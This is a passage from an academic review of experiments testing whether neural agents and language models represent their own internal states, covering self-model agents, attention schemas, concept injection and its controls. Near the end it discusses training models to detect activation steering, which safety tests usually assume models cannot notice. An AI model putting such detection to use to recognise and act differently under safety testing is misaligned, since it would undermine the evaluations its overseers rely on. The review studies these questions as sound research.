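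It is less clear how much of this the self-model computes beyond what its inputs already provide. Those inputs include the action scores and two measures of uncertainty, and a narrow lead for the top action already indicates uncertainty. The self-model might do little more than relay this information. Measuring how well the inputs alone predict correctness would help to show whether it does. The principal component comparison doesn't help, because the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that reveal errors.

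In another control, Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model running. The AUROC was 0.492, compared with 0.856 for intact agents, and the agents declined 13.6 per cent of bets instead of 4.4 per cent. (The intact figure is 0.856 here rather than 0.92 because this calculation counted agents that made no errors as 0.50.) The wiring doesn't guarantee this result, since the self-model still received its other inputs. The result counts against the worry that the self-model would become overconfident without a workspace to monitor. But the agent's answers also depend on the workspace, so disabling it probably turned them into guesses, and only a module that still had the cue could tell which guesses were correct. The result is therefore weak evidence that the self-model normally tracks the workspace.

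One agent had a self-model module but never learned to use it, and its AUROC was about 0.5 even with the module intact. Phua found almost no information about correctness in the agent's workspace, although a simple probe on the workspace still did better than the self-model. Treating every agent with a self-model as a positive control would have mislabelled this one.

On Harding's criteria, z_self plausibly represents something, because it carries information, the agent uses that information to bet, and it can be wrong. The case is stronger than for the compiled reporting network, whose output had a purpose only because the builder assigned it one. Phua's training rewarded confidence that matched the agent's own success. But it would also have rewarded a good judgement of the cue's difficulty, so the training doesn't settle whether z_self is about the agent or the cue.

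### Robustness and complexity

Phua also injected noise into the workspace. Agents with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when the noise was only about 4 per cent as large as the normal signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent even at 50 per cent noise. They remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend on the workspace alone, so something else about how they were built or trained must have helped. If Phua had only compared agents with and without a self-model, the robustness would have looked like a benefit of self-monitoring.

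The agents also produced a negative result for perturbational complexity, a measure related to integrated information. To measure it in people, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response, and calculate how hard the recording is to compress. Perturbational complexity is higher in conscious people than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua's version disturbs an agent with noise and compresses the record of its later activity.

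| Agent | Perturbational complexity |
|---|---|
| Feedforward, no memory | 0.84 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 |
| Workspace | 0.33 |

If greater integration meant greater complexity, the workspace agent should have scored highest. Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes activity more repetitive and so easier to compress, while the other agents' scores may be high partly because they respond to the disturbance in a disorganised way. Those agents have no workspace, so the test can't disturb the same internal variable in all three, which may explain part of the gap. Phua doesn't think the result refutes the measure in people, but it is a clear warning about using the measure on agents, because the feedforward agent scored highest despite having no feedback.

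### Attention schemas, built in or learned

Other researchers have given agents a model of their own attention. They draw on attention schema theory, which holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to help control it, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to catch a falling ball. The agent sees a 10 × 10 grid in which noise turns each pixel on half the time. A 3 × 3 spotlight removes the noise inside it, and the agent has to keep the spotlight on the ball while moving a paddle underneath to catch it. The agent's attention schema is a second grid, hard-wired to show exactly where the spotlight is, so the agent only has to learn how to use it. The agent learned the game with the schema, but its performance dropped sharply when Wilterson and Graziano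 disabled the schema after training. An agent that never had a schema learned poorly.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent could learn the copying too. Their second grid contains a square that starts in the same position as the spotlight, but the agent moves the two separately and nothing forces them to match.

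| Square in the second grid | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved as the agent learned | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Hard-wired to copy the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Absent throughout training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The learned square was as useful as the hard-wired copy, although it didn't follow the spotlight exactly. A classifier predicted the spotlight's position from the square correctly 61 per cent of the time. Guessing among the 64 possible positions would give 1.6 per cent, but a square that moved at random gave 40 per cent, because the square and the spotlight start together and both move down one row at each step, so their positions match fairly often without any learning. The evidence for a learned schema is therefore the 21-point difference, together with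 the fall in reward when the square moves at random.

Piefke and colleagues also trained an agent with every pixel outside the spotlight turned on, which makes the spotlight obvious. The agent's square still revealed more about the spotlight than a random square would, but moving the square at random barely affected the agent's reward. A probe would find a schema in this agent too, even though the agent hardly needs it. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so this result comes from a single agent. They also gave their agents a ready-made square with three possible movements, so they haven't shown that a schema would develop without that square.

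Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, fixed the attention schema's place in the agent and let training determine its content. They compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a recurrent module. In the version based on the theory, the module learns to predict the result of attention and switches individual attention scores on or off. Agents with this version did best in cooperative games, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also tried variants, such as removing the switching or applying it to actions, but none kept the switching and dropped the prediction, so the benefit may have nothing to do with the agent modelling its attention.

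In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted this design to networks that classify images. They recorded one network's attention, scrambled half of the recordings, and trained a second network to identify the scrambled ones.

| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has none |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
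| Sender has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema added about 6 points on average, while giving the sender one added about 22, so a schema mainly made a network easier for others to read. Extra complexity doesn't seem to explain this effect, because networks with a schema were no better at learning a second image task. In a separate game, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged a reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without one.

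The sender's advantage may again come from the switching. A network with a schema sets some of its attention scores to zero before anyone records them. Scrambling the scores could disturb the pattern of zeros and so be detectable whether or not the network had learned to predict its attention. A network trained to switch its attention without predicting it would be a suitable control.

### Becoming easy to predict

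Farrell and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that learning to predict itself makes a network more predictable. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, had tested this idea on networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews. They added outputs that had to predict the activations of one or more of the network's own inner layers. The loss was

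L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (â − a)²

where L_c is the classification error, a is an actual activation, â is the network's prediction of it, n is the number of activations predicted, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

Networks trained with self-prediction became simpler. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they effectively used fewer parameters, according to one estimate. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same and improved slightly on film reviews, but the smallest digit networks stopped learning the digits properly when self-prediction counted for too much in training.

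In self-prediction, unlike ordinary prediction, both the prediction â and the target activation a depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activation easier to predict. Suppose a hidden unit is 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest. The best constant prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25. If training makes the unit's activations ten times smaller, the values become 0 and 1, the best constant prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. Making the unit's weights in the classifier ten times larger leaves the classifications unchanged. The error has fallen by 99 per cent, but the network is no better at predicting which of the two values the unit has.

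Shrinking can't be the whole explanation, since on its own it would have made the final weights larger and more spread out, and they became less spread out. But the example shows why low prediction error is poor evidence of self-knowledge. The digit networks also had an easier way to score well, because their final layer receives as input the hidden layer it has to predict and could copy it. A useful comparison would be to penalise large activations directly, which amounts to always predicting 0. If that made the networks just as simple, self-prediction would not be needed to explain the effect.

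*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a network that has to predict its own next internal state can succeed trivially by giving every input the same state. The all-zero quine describes itself perfectly for much the same reason. In Premakumar and colleagues' networks, the classification task discourages complete collapse, because the network can't tell digits apart if they all produce the same activations.

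A common remedy for collapse is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as fixed when training adjusts the weights. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that this prevents collapse in linear models, and *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds that it keeps classes apart in a model simple enough to solve exactly. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) attributes whether a linear model collapses to the balance between two forces in training, and argues that seven known remedies all work by shifting that balance.

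For self-prediction, a stop-gradient on the target activations *a* would remove the direct reward for making them easier to predict. Training could still change them through the gradient of the prediction, which is computed from the same activations. Blocking that gradient too would prevent the self-prediction loss from changing the rest of the network, but the predictor would then be an ordinary probe.

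Another approach is to have the network predict something it can't simplify. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, the builders fix the network's structure, and the learner must predict what happens when it disturbs pairs of parts it hasn't yet tried. Its average error fell from 0.0335 after 4 paired experiments to 0.0148 after 56. When the experimenters shuffled which result belonged to which intervention, the error was 0.0740, against 0.0138 with the correct pairing, so the learner had picked up more than the typical size of the effects. It recovered redundant parts well but not parts that work only in combination, and using its self-model to choose repairs was not significantly better than remembering past results.

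### Choosing controls

Phua's agents can serve as positive controls for reflexive structure, provided the builder confirms that each self-model has learned something. They are more realistic than compiled networks because the self-model learns how to encode its summary during training. The experimenter still knows from the wiring where the self-model is, so a test that misses it has clearly failed.

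Agents built with a self-model need a negative control with the same layout, and the cue-reading module could serve as one. The builder would train the self-model and the cue-reading module on the same correctness labels, then add noise to the workspace on some trials without changing the cue. Suppose all the cues are equally clear, and half the trials have noise, which lowers accuracy on those trials from 95 to 55 per cent. The cue-reading module gives every trial the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. A self-model that gives high confidence on trials without noise and low confidence on trials with it scores about 0.77. Both modules should see noisy trials during training, because otherwise a real self-model might fail only because it wasn't trained on them.

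The falling-ball game provides controls for probes. The accuracy of the hard-wired schema is known by construction, and the randomly moving square shows how much a probe can find without any learning. The learned square in the game where the spotlight is obvious is a harder case, because the agent barely uses it even though it is a real record.

Networks trained to predict their own activations are weaker candidates, since they may score well by copying their activations or making them simpler. They could still help check whether a test wrongly classifies a simple network as one that represents itself.

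None of these modules gives a same-order theorist a clear positive control. *Illusionism Big and Small* classifies the attention schema theory as a version of higher-order theory, because the model of attention is a separate, second representation. Phua also built the self-model with higher-order theories in mind, and when it is zeroed, the workspace can still guide action as before. Liu and colleagues' design comes closest to integration, because the module both predicts attention and changes it. A same-order theorist would still want evidence that the module and attention are integrated in Kriegel's sense.

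## Language models with injected concepts

Ordinary language models aren't built with a self-model, so an experimenter doesn't know where a monitor would be, or whether there is one. But the experimenter can know about one internal event by causing it. In concept injection, they change the model's activations by adding a vector that represents a concept, then ask the model whether it detects anything. They can check the answer against what they did.

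### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Injecting the vector v at strength α changes the activations at one layer from h to h + αv. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model claims to detect an injection before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

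Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey also ran 100 trials without an injection, and none of the production models made a false report, though the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Some "helpful-only" variants, which were trained to avoid refusals, made many false reports, but three of the variants detected injections at rates well above their false-report rates. Models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on text, also made many false reports, and none did better than chance overall.

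These false positive rates measure how often a model claims to detect an injection in trials without one. Measuring how often an experimenter wrongly concludes that a model represents its own states would require negative controls, meaning models known not to do so, which ordinary language models with injected concepts don't provide.

### Biases towards "yes"

An injection might disturb the model enough to make it more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the model didn't answer yes more often.

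The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that this control can miss a bias. A model's preference for "yes" over "no" is a difference in logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and an injection raises the difference by 5. If the difference starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005 to 0.7 per cent, and the model still almost always answers "no". If it starts at −2, the probability rises from 12 to 95 per cent. The same bias could therefore change the answer about injections without changing the answer about whether the Earth is flat.

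The post compared the logits directly in 14 open models. On average, injections raised the preference for "yes" by only 0.013 more on the detection question than on factual questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so the average doesn't show that every model has the same bias. The post's explanation is that injections make models less certain, which weakens a strong preference for either answer.

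Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 and 50 such trials, respectively. Injection again caused little bias in the answers to most unrelated questions. But when the question resembled the original, Qwen gave false answers under injection. At one setting it said it could feel hands in 29 per cent of trials, and in 16.3 per cent it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the question about the cow correctly.

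At many layers, the models were also as likely to report an injection in another model, about which they had no evidence, as in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald still think detection is real at some layers, because the rate for the original question was higher there than for any of these controls. They had earlier thought that the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model was evidence of direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself lowered the rate about as much as asking about another model did.

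### Detection without identification

The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen gave 4,733 specific wrong answers, and 75 per cent of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. If the models detected injections by reading the injected concept, their wrong answers should at least have been related to it.

Correctly naming the injected concept adds less evidence of self-representation than it seems to, because the injection may act directly on the model's choice of words. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has already claimed to detect something may name bread for that reason alone. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as with continued injection, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection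 was at later layers. When injection continued through the reply, wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words in, while correct ones could take around 43.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about the injection. The model could detect the injection only through what its attention layers had stored from the earlier text. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of counting sampled replies.

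| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on how a model could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document raised sensitivity by almost 40 percentage points and false reports by 0.6 points. Injection shifted responses to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But responses to some questions the model already answered unreliably, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than responses to the question about injections.

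The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75 to 38 per cent. Qwen's result also depended on how the prompt described the intervention. With the document, its accuracy was 70 per cent when the prompt correctly mentioned injected activations, and 84 per cent when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. This difference does not suggest that Qwen identified the intervention, since a "yes" to the question about fine-tuning is correlated with injection but false.

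A model's denial is also poor evidence that it has no information about an injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations of Qwen's intermediate layers into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" under injection came close to 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Looking only at sampled replies would have missed this. The researchers say their evidence shows that the model can report interventions, but not that it monitors its own states.

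### Classifiers that see only the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation that is about another representation, which they call second-order computation. They use the first condition to challenge experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations.

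In one such experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read sentences describing people's actions, some unethical. They measured how far the activations for each sentence pointed along a chosen direction and sorted the sentences into two groups by that measure. The model then saw sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to show that the model could access them.

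Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's input embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. These classifiers matched or beat the model when the labels came from the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For labels based on a probe for unethical actions, the control was instead a new probe trained on shuffled ethical labels. The activations still determined the new probe's direction, but it no longer corresponded to ethics. With this probe, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

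In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a question, such as what the capital of France is, along with a false claim that it is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations encoded the true and false answers, sorted each measurement into one of three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome".

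| Model and answer measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from about 450 examples, while each model had 30 in its prompt. The comparison shows that the models could have reached these scores without access to their activations, though not that they lack that access. Anyone testing self-reports should therefore train a classifier on the inputs alone before treating a high score as evidence of self-representation.

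### Prompt manipulations mistaken for injections

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" is true exactly when "something is unusual" is true, so we can't tell from the model's accuracy which one it is reporting.

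They separated the two with a prompt manipulation they call the "gaslight" condition. Before asking the usual question, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it. They added nothing to the activations. The only possible answers were that there was an injection or that there wasn't.

| Model | Reports injection: ordinary prompt | Reports injection: real injection | Reports injection: prompt manipulation |
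|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The choice of negative control can greatly change the measured false positive rate. Gemma's rate was zero on ordinary prompts but 48.5 per cent on manipulated ones, more than four times its detection rate for real injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also made few false reports on ordinary prompts but labelled many prompt manipulations as injections.

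These models had no option for saying that someone had manipulated the prompt, so "injection" may have been the closest answer. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option. With one version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What happened | Reports nothing | Reports injection | Reports prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
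| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model was much better at reporting that something had happened than at identifying what it was. When it reported either kind of intervention, it chose "injection" 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent of the time after a prompt manipulation. It could therefore distinguish the two slightly, though results varied widely between concepts. With the main version of the prompt, the model performed near chance. Llama-3.1-8B also failed to tell the two interventions apart, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

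Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they accept that training could probably teach models to separate the two interventions. Their test can't show whether a model meets the second condition. A model might represent its internal state correctly without knowing whether the text or an injection caused it. It might also tell the two apart by some difference in its activations, without representing the state as its own.

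### A rule that announces tampering

Singh and colleagues describe a system that could report injections reliably without monitoring itself. It would print "my activations were altered" whenever the length, or norm, of its activations passed a threshold. The system is useful for validation because someone could build it.

Normalisation would hide this length from the next layer, but the builder can recover it with a fixed reference value, like the ones in Sah's arithmetic circuits. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and a spare one always holds the value 1. The root mean square of the activations is their length divided by 64, so after normalisation the layer reads the spare value as

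r = 64 / length.

If the activations normally have a length of 80, r is 0.80. An injection of length 60 at right angles to them raises the total length to √(80² + 60²) = 100, and r falls to 0.64. The builder adds one unit that makes the model answer "yes" to the question about injections whenever r is below 0.7.

This model would detect every such injection and make no false reports on ordinary prompts. Because the injected vector also makes the word for its concept more likely, the model might name the concept correctly. It could therefore score higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on Lindsey's test, and an experimenter who relied on the test would conclude that the model represents its own states.

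Singh and colleagues suggest separating the cue, activation length, from the event, an injection. A strange prompt that raised the length to 95 would lower r to 0.67 and cause a false report. An injection of length 60 pointing partly against the existing activations, with a cosine of −0.375, would leave the total length at 80, and the model would fail to report it. In a network built this way, the experimenter knows in advance that both errors should occur.

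Whether the network is a negative control depends on the property under test. It acts on a record of its own activations, so it has a minimal reflexive structure. Singh and colleagues would deny that it introspects, because a detector that triggers a sentence needn't represent anything as an internal state. They would take three things as stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of a representation:

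- the signal responds to the right range of cases
- other parts of the model use it, for example to express doubt
- it tracks the event itself and not only a cue such as length

### Gates that hold back a report

Behaviour alone can't distinguish the length detector from a monitor, so researchers have looked for the mechanism inside models that report injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced it in Gemma3-27B using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret.

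The study found two groups of features. "Gates" make the model say no and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger, each in its own preferred direction. Together, the carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to say yes.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates by swapping their activity between runs with and without an injection.

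| Intervention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Return gates to their no-injection values during an injection | 39.5% detected | 10.1% detected |
| Give gates their injection values when there is no injection | 0% false reports | Up to 25.1% false reports |
| Return gates to their no-injection values, but tell the model there was an injection and ask it to name the concept | 57.7% named correctly | 46.2% named correctly |

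The false reports in the second row are good evidence that the gates help cause the report. The third row shows that the model could often still name the concept after losing most of its ability to detect the injection. Like Lederman and Mahowald's results, this suggests that detection and identification are largely separate.

Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the differences between their vectors, A − B and B − A. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both differences triggered detection. A single direction that means "yes" can't fully explain this, because if A − B pushed the model towards "yes", B − A would push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues also ruled out the length of the injected vector as the explanation.

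The gating appears to develop after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not a concept had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, false reports fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Training models to refuse requests also seems to suppress true reports of injected concepts. Removing the activation direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false report rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The original detection rate therefore greatly understated what the model could detect.

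### Separating "whether" from "where"

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues reported a test that is harder to pass with a bias towards "yes" in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The experimenter injects a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". Zou and colleagues scored only the first word of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as evidence.

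| Model | Correct position after an injection | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10 per cent of the time. The reported rates are averages over six kinds of label, and the results varied greatly between them. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama falsely reported a position in 87 per cent of trials without an injection. The detection rates are also somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

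Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate" attention heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 per cent of all the heads, influence whether a model reports a position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. To separate these roles, they took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models reported the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent. Restoring the gate heads' no-injection outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried a position.

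Two controls make simple explanations less likely. When the injected vectors were random but had the same length as the concept vectors, the models located the injection less often than chance, which rules out a detector based on vector length alone. Accuracy was also low when the list contained the concept's word but nothing was injected. This partly addresses the concern raised by the prompt manipulation, since the odd word didn't lead the model to its position as an injection did. But a word in a list is a much milder disturbance than a paragraph telling the model it is obsessed.

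### What the mechanisms leave open

Macar's and Zou's teams have shown that some models' reports depend on particular internal components, and that changing those components changes the reports. Singh's team has shown that accurate reports in Lindsey's test don't require a representation of the model's own state. These findings are compatible, because a mechanism that is real, distributed over many features and more than a bias towards "yes" can still be a general detector of unusual activity.

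Many of the gate features that Macar and colleagues found are associated with negative answers to questions in general, so they may not be specific to questions about the model itself. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a change in one's own activations is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. By that standard, a general anomaly detector can introspect. Singh and colleagues require the detector to represent the state as a state. Swapping activations can't show which standard is right.

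The length detector would pass the gate interventions, although its mechanism is a single threshold. Its one added unit is on during an injection and off otherwise. Returning the unit to its no-injection value would eliminate every detection, and switching it on without an injection would produce a false report every time. Opposite injections would also both trigger it, as long as they are at right angles to the existing activations. These results therefore do not prove self-representation. Injecting random vectors of the same length would reveal the mechanism, because the network would detect them as easily as concepts.

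A harder negative control would replace the threshold with many detectors, each tuned to a different direction, that together suppress a default "no". If built to respond more to concepts than to random vectors, this control would closely resemble the mechanism in Gemma. To distinguish it from a monitor, an experimenter would have to check whether its signal responds to the right range of cases and whether the model uses that signal for anything besides answering the question. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to detect injections, but those models might succeed through a mechanism that the fine-tuning installed.

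## Language models trained to report their own states

Fine-tuning can provide a limited positive control. A language model that has learned to report changes in its own activations resembles an ordinary model much more than a compiled transformer does, and experimenters can measure how often its reports are right without knowing how it produces them.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight ordinary language models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and used a model trained to report its own states to check the test. The test takes a question from a standard benchmark, changes one part of the model's computation, and asks the model whether anything changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no ordinary model's answers usefully distinguished a real change from no change.

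### Five controls and how far they went

| Control | Purpose | As carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham runs, with no change | Show how often the model reports a change anyway | In every experiment |
| Random perturbation with equal impact | Separates noticing the particular change from noticing disruption | Impact matched in one model of eight |
| Text-only observer | Shows what a reader could infer from the visible text | Only the weakest of three planned observers |
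| Fine-tuned known positive | Shows that the procedure registers correct reports | One model, one kind of change |
| Linear probe | Shows that the change leaves a readable trace | Two models |

Earlier studies matched random vectors to concept vectors by length. Ferrara objects that a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one of the same length. Ferrara therefore adjusted the random vector's strength to make both shift the next-word probabilities by the same amount. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the shifts were 0.231 and 0.234 (0 means no change). For Mistral-7B, the random perturbation was about 40 per cent too strong, and for the other six models Ferrara used a random vector of fixed length.

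The observer is a second, undisturbed copy of the model that answers the same question about the first. In the main experiments, the question came before the model had written anything, so the observer saw only the benchmark prompt. This limitation matters little for a null result, because the observer is used to check whether a success has another explanation.

Some planned measurements produced no usable data. Most of the changes didn't correspond to a concept, so models couldn't be right or wrong about which concept had changed. A condition meant to catch unprompted remarks yielded no pairs to compare.

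### The null result

Let H be the share of real changes that a model reports, and F the share of sham runs on which it reports one. For yes-or-no answers,

AUROC = 1/2 + (H − F)/2 and d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that always answers "yes" has equal H and F, so it gets an AUROC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0.

The largest experiment compared 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The pooled AUROC was about 0.5007, which amounts to roughly 16 more reports of a change in the real runs than in the shams. Ferrara's equivalence test excluded any advantage above 0.15 percentage points of AUROC for these two models (p < 0.0001). The experiment on all eight models had only 508 usable pairs and gave a pooled d′ of 0.000, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.043.

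The bound is tight partly because the answers barely varied. In the eight-model experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on every readable trial, and Mistral-7B reported a change on 95 per cent of real runs and 90 per cent of shams. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores close to 0.5 however many trials it gets, so the bound describes how the models answer this prompt more than what they could report under a different one.

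Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the known positive, on 400 real changes and 400 shams, then tested it on 100 changes in new random directions and 100 shams. It classified all 200 correctly. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so the standard correction replaces the hit rate of 100 per cent with 99.5 and the false-alarm rate of 0 per cent with 0.5, which gives a d′ of 5.15. With 100 trials of each kind, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent.

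This shows that the prompt, answer format and scoring can register a correct report. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for other kinds of change, because the known positive learned to detect a random direction written over the activations at the first three tokens, whereas the series of strengths for the two main models scaled the existing activations up or down.

### A trace in the activations

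A linear probe distinguished real runs from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B, on 48 held-out examples each. In 200 attempts with shuffled labels, no probe did as well. Probes on later layers made no errors. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the models' internal states and that the failure lies in the path from internal state to verbal report.

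The probe supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It learned from 144 labelled examples and read an average over the whole prompt, while the ordinary models had no examples. Overwriting or rescaling activations can be expected to make them look different, so a classifier's success at spotting the difference doesn't show that the model had a record of the change and failed to express it.

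One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always denied that anything had changed, but its stated confidence in the denial averaged 0.62 after a real change and 0.86 after a sham (AUROC 0.647). This AUROC was the largest of eight estimates, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The lower confidence could also be a general effect of disruption. If a random perturbation of equal impact lowered confidence just as much, the drop would not be specific to the change.

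### Why other experiments found detection

Some of the models did respond to a different disturbance, a random vector. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 6.7 per cent of real runs and 4.5 per cent of shams, but on 38.0 per cent of runs with the random vector. Those rates don't come from matched pairs, but taken at face value they imply an AUROC of about 0.67 for telling the random vector from a sham. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often with the random vector than with the intended change. Ferrara takes this as a sign that reports respond to disturbance in general and not to the particular part that changed, which is close to what critics of concept injection have argued.

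The results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict more directly. The model scored 0.482 in the eight-model experiment, on only 56 pairs, yet Zou and colleagues found that it could often locate injected concepts. Differences in protocol could explain this. Zou and colleagues scored only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, while the eight-model experiment did not select concepts this way and used one layer and, for most models, one strength. The prompt also matters, since a document about introspection had raised detection in a Qwen model from almost nothing to about 40 per cent.

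Model size may also matter. Singh and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1-70B, with no special training, detected injections so well that by Lindsey's standard it would be substantially more introspective than the Claude model he tested. But it then failed to tell injections from prompt manipulations. Ferrara limits the negative conclusion to the kinds of change, places and model sizes in the study, and these positive results are a good reason to take that limit seriously.

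### Steering-awareness training

The method for the known positive came from *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025). Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and researchers who use it in safety tests usually assume that the model can't detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect steering.

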